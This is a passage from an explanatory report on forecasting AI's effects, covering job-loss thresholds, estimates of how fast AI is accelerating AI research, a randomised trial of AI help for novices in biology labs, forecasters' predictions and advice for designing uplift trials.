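| 0.80 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 17 | 13 |
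| 0.95 | 34 | 15 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 18 |

The line fits the first three rows well. At a score of 1, firms no longer lose anything by growing, and a single giant AI firm can supply a large market more cheaply than many small ones.

Jobs can disappear long before that point. In one version of the example, 12 specialist workers, half coders and half writers, compete with firms staffed only by AI. Running a copy of the AI costs 1 unit, and people will work for any wage of at least 1. In teams of six, each person produces 13.8 units of output. The AI's competence stays fixed while its coordination improves. When its coordination is 0.80, the formulas in the example give 12.2 units of output per copy, and at 0.84 they give 13.4. People are still the cheaper option at both levels, so all 12 have jobs. Near 0.85 the AI overtakes them, the human firms close, and employment falls from 12 to zero.

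The decline is smoother when people and AI work in the same firm, because the firm can replace its staff a little at a time. In another version, a mixed firm's specialist staff falls steadily from 4.6 to none as the AI's competence rises from 3 to 3.3. That is an improvement of only 10%, so even a steady decline could happen quickly.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios based on the model's assumptions, not forecasts. The numbers are invented, and nobody has a way to place real AI systems on the coordination scale. The researchers think current systems are still poor at coordinating, and cite a 2025 study in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning tasks by 39% to 70%. It is unknown whether AI will ever reach a score of 1 on the scale.

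A national economy might also change more smoothly than a single market. If a hundred industries crossed their thresholds at different times over ten years, total employment would fall gradually, and a straight-line forecast might be fairly accurate. But the industries might cross at nearly the same time, because many of them buy the same few AI models and get each upgrade on the same day.

A threshold is easier to forecast by comparing costs than by counting jobs. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure, and the example with 12 workers illustrates why. If the AI firms' costs set the market price and coordination is 0.80, human specialists can earn 13% more than the minimum they would accept. This premium falls to 3% at 0.84 and to zero at about 0.85. A researcher who counted jobs at 0.80 and 0.84 would find no change, but by comparing the cost of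 doing the same work with a human team and with AI alone, they would find the gap closing quickly and could estimate when it would disappear.

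## Using trials of AI tools to forecast AI progress and risk

Forecasters also use trials of AI tools to predict how fast AI will improve. A tool that speeds up the programmers and researchers who build AI models can bring the next model sooner, and that model may be a better tool. Other trials measure how much AI helps an untrained person do something dangerous, and forecasters use the results to predict harm.

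### From a measured speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, wants to know when AI companies could manage without human programmers. It calls this milestone the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) proposed a simple way to estimate when it will arrive.

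Their model starts from uplift, which here means how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model follows the gain, which is uplift minus one, and assumes that it doubles at a fixed rate:

> months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were that uplift was 2x, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would give an uplift of 20x. On these guesses, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

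A trial can supply only one of these inputs, the current uplift. METR's late-2025 trial of programmers implied an uplift of about 1.2x for returning developers and 1.04x for new ones. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value, because developers had withheld the tasks where AI helped most from the trial. The table shows the months remaining for several starting points. The seven-month column only illustrates a slower trend, which nobody proposed.

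| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (Anthropic staff's own estimate) | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 1.2x (METR, returning developers) | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 1.04x (METR, new developers) | 31 | 44 | 62 |

The 33 months should probably run from around the end of 2025, when METR collected its data. They would then end in the second half of 2028 rather than May 2029.

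The model's forecast changes little with the uplift needed. Raising the uplift from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's more detailed model, adds only three and a half months. Halving the current gain adds one doubling time. An error in the doubling time affects the forecast most, because the doubling time multiplies everything else.

### Where the doubling time comes from

A single trial cannot measure a doubling time, because it measures the gain at only one point in time. Lifland and colleagues based their doubling time on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift. The answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Part of that rise came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference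 to colleagues who had the impression that the trend was slower.

This estimate of the doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. But if they reported the gain correctly at first and tripled it at the end, a reported rise from 0.25 to 3 would mean a true rise from 0.25 to 1, and the real doubling time would be three and a half months instead of two. Staff may well have become more excited as the tools got better. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier risk report by Anthropic, thought that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and people's poor record at judging their own speed.

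Repeated trials would be a better source, but they would have to be precise. Suppose two trials a year apart find uplifts of 1.2x and 1.8x. The gain has doubled twice in twelve months, from 0.2 to 0.8, so the formula gives 27 more months to reach 20x. If the true uplift in the first trial was 1.1x, the forecast falls to 18 months, and if it was 1.3x, it rises to 39. An error of that size would be ordinary, since METR's first developer trial had a standard error of about nine percentage points.

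We can't calculate a doubling time from METR's two developer trials. The first found a slowdown, so the gain was negative, and a negative gain can't reach 19 by doubling. METR's later pilot, in which people with a newer Claude model worked 1.8x as fast as people with an older one, does measure change between models. But converting that change into doublings requires knowing how much the older model helped. If the older model gave a 1.5x speedup, the gain rose from 0.5 to 1.7, or 1.8 doublings. If it gave 3x, the gain rose from 2 to 4.4, or 1.1 doublings.

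Lifland and colleagues also estimated the date from AI companies' revenue and from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. They found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because each method relies on a guess about what value corresponds to the Automated Coder. After weighing everything, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland put a 10% chance on a date after October 2070.

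### One company's pace of progress

In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic cast doubt on these forecasts. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance.

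A doubling of a company's overall progress is a much bigger change than a doubling of its programmers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from one to the other. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) With round numbers, her reasoning goes like this:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double.
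2. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of researchers' uplift, so a threefold pace needs a ninefold uplift.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more.

Cotra's range after the second step was 4x to 9x. Her final estimate was roughly 10x, which she called very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

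By the same steps, even a randomised trial showing that AI doubled researchers' speed would have suggested only a small speedup in overall progress. Better methods would arrive √2, or 1.4, times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for research staff, which by this rule gives about 1.15x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

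After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably come in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

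| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

These dates span well over a year. The group published them quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Only the first method allows for AI speeding up its own improvement after today.

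### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra notes that the redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The remaining public evidence is mostly a comparison of scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, before and after October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4x when the calculation includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz, who finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, grants that the public models alone could support a different explanation, in which Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and the trend otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation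 hard to defend.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's help. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures by April. It attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new training method like that would raise the index whether or not AI helped develop it. METR believes that other factors contributed more than AI's help to the acceleration in late 2025.

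A noisy and surprising estimate should be adjusted toward what forecasters expected beforehand. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.25x and thought anything from 1x to 1.6x plausible. If she treats METR's range of 1.3x to 3x as a 95% interval and combines the two on a logarithmic scale, she ends up at about 1.4x, not 2x. For the first row of the table, Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's figure, which treats the figure as correct. They had reasons to do this, since METR had seen far more evidence than it could publish and the old model had evidently been overconfident. But a reader who trusts the unpublished evidence less than they do should also move the forecast date less.

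### A trial that contradicted the benchmarks

Companies and governments worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. Until recently they judged this risk mostly by benchmarks, with alarming results. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But a written test can't show whether a novice with an AI model can do the physical work.

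*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on a series of basic laboratory tasks without anyone to guide them. All of them could use the internet, and half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of the time. The main outcome was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks.

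Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, AI could plausibly have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A trial this size would reliably detect a difference only if about one in five of the AI users had succeeded, roughly three times the rate in the other group. The result is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a dramatic effect, but it can't settle whether there was a modest one.

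There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached that step. On one core task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

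Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most useful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it came to think it less helpful. METR's programmers, by contrast, still believed after weeks of work that AI was speeding them up. Failing at a physical task probably gives clearer feedback than finishing a piece of code late.

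### Whether such trials understate the risk

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, argues that it could have understated what AI makes possible. A trial's results depend on the user as well as the model, and many novices are slow to learn how to get good answers. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the AI diagnose it. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects, and that they should not be the only basis for judging risk.

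Other conditions of the trial made the task easier. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, every material they needed, and four hours of training in using AI, all of which someone acting alone would have to find. Neither group closely resembles a determined person with a year to spare, so it seems wiser to use the trial as a baseline for novices than as an estimate of danger.

A simpler reason to expect the figure to rise is that the models tested were outdated by the time the results appeared. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results were published six months after it ended. If the gain from AI in laboratory work doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding, it would have grown 2.3-fold in those six months. Nobody has shown that it grows that fast, and physical skill may improve much more slowly than coding.

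### Recording predictions before the result

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to write down what they expected before anyone knew the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
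| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Without these predictions, people could easily say afterwards that everybody knew novices fail in laboratories. The predictions also show which beliefs the trial could test. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27%, about 21 people would have finished instead of four, a gap too large for chance to explain.

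Before they learned the trial's result, the forecasters put the chance of a very large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, at 0.3%. They said they would raise this to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would therefore only about double the estimated risk, since much else has to happen before a skill leads to an outbreak. After learning the actual result, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

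The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the differences between the groups are noisy. Experts had also overestimated how much AI would help in METR's first developer trial. In both cases, people seem to have predicted what a person would do with the AI from what it could do alone.

AI models can make such predictions themselves. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models economists' registered study plans, nearly all for randomised studies, and asked them to predict the effects the studies would find. She turned off web search and used only papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

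The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on the 862 questions it was eligible for, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. Its squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always guessing zero. Its stated ranges were about as reliable as they should be, and it was less certain about the effects that turned out to be hard to predict.

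This could provide what shrinkage needs, a prior from a source that others can check. Suppose a model predicts an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, with a typical error of 0.12, and a small trial then finds 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15. The combined estimate is about 0.22. A ministry could get the prior in an afternoon before its pilot began, so nobody could accuse it of picking the number after seeing the results.

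But the models were predicting trial effects, and even a perfect prediction of a pilot's result leaves out everything that changes when a whole country adopts the treatment. Vivalt's sample also consists of economics studies, many of which resemble earlier ones. Trials of a new kind of AI tool have few precedents, and human experts predicted their results badly, so AI's errors in predicting them would probably be larger than those she reports.

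### Advice for the next trials

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in fields from biology to software, and grouped their difficulties into nine challenges. Most are old problems that AI makes worse, such as control groups getting the treatment and participants differing in skill. The only one they class as native to AI is keeping the treatment the same when a company can update a chatbot overnight or change what it refuses to answer.

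The remedies that the interviewees proposed include:

- frozen versions of a model that stay available for the whole study
- shared libraries of tasks, so that results from different trials are comparable
- agreed rules about what the control group may use
- training that brings every participant to a similar level with AI
- phased rollouts, which let researchers compare early and late users when nobody will accept a control group

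Each remedy has drawbacks. A frozen model keeps the comparison clean but is out of date by the time anyone reads the results, and training everyone to use AI well makes a trial less like ordinary life. The sample of interviewees was also narrow, with only one from an AI company. Three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the published uplift trials leave out some of the most sensitive ones.

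The organiser of the laboratory trial wants a large trial about every six months. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial. They would therefore keep using benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check whether those benchmarks are informative. He estimates that his own trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, and says skilled staff are harder to find than money. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another AI model costs little.

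This plan works only if a company can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Repeating the laboratory trial unchanged would also be a poor way to track the trend. With four or five people finishing in each group, the true success rate could double between two trials without anyone being able to detect it. Measuring how far each participant got, as Hong and colleagues did, uses information from everyone and would probably detect a change much sooner.

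### Whether caution has paid off

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was higher than forecasters expected, although early trials of AI have often disappointed and might lead a cautious forecaster to expect less change than enthusiasts do. Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up. Lifland and colleagues were already forecasting very fast progress, but their August model had assigned a very low probability to a speed-up that large.

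Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked for signs of faster progress in benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power. Todd judged that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's work at Anthropic now suggests otherwise. METR's own expectations had also changed a lot. In August 2025, its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that if trends held, AI agents might in under a decade match human researchers on projects lasting months.

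Low forecasts were more accurate for the laboratory trial, where superforecasters predicted the lowest success rates and came closest to the result. Low forecasts seem to be more accurate when predicting what a group of students will manage with current models, but less accurate when predicting what models will be able to do in 18 months. After learning the result, the median forecaster in the laboratory survey predicted that if someone repeated the trial in 2030, 11% of the AI group would succeed, up from 5% in 2025. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so 11% may prove too low, though no one has repeated the trial yet.

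The surprise about AI research rests largely on one estimate for one company, so it doesn't show that cautious forecasts will always be too low. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 by August. In the August update, he and his colleagues judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of their *AI 2027* scenario. By November they thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

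The forecasts went wrong mainly because they applied results from one date to a later one. METR's programmers in early 2025 probably did work more slowly with AI, and the novices probably did get little help from the models of that summer, but neither result was much use for predicting 2027. The organiser of the laboratory trial concludes from this that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Safeguards take months to develop, and a company that waits for a significant result will still be building them when the next model is in use.
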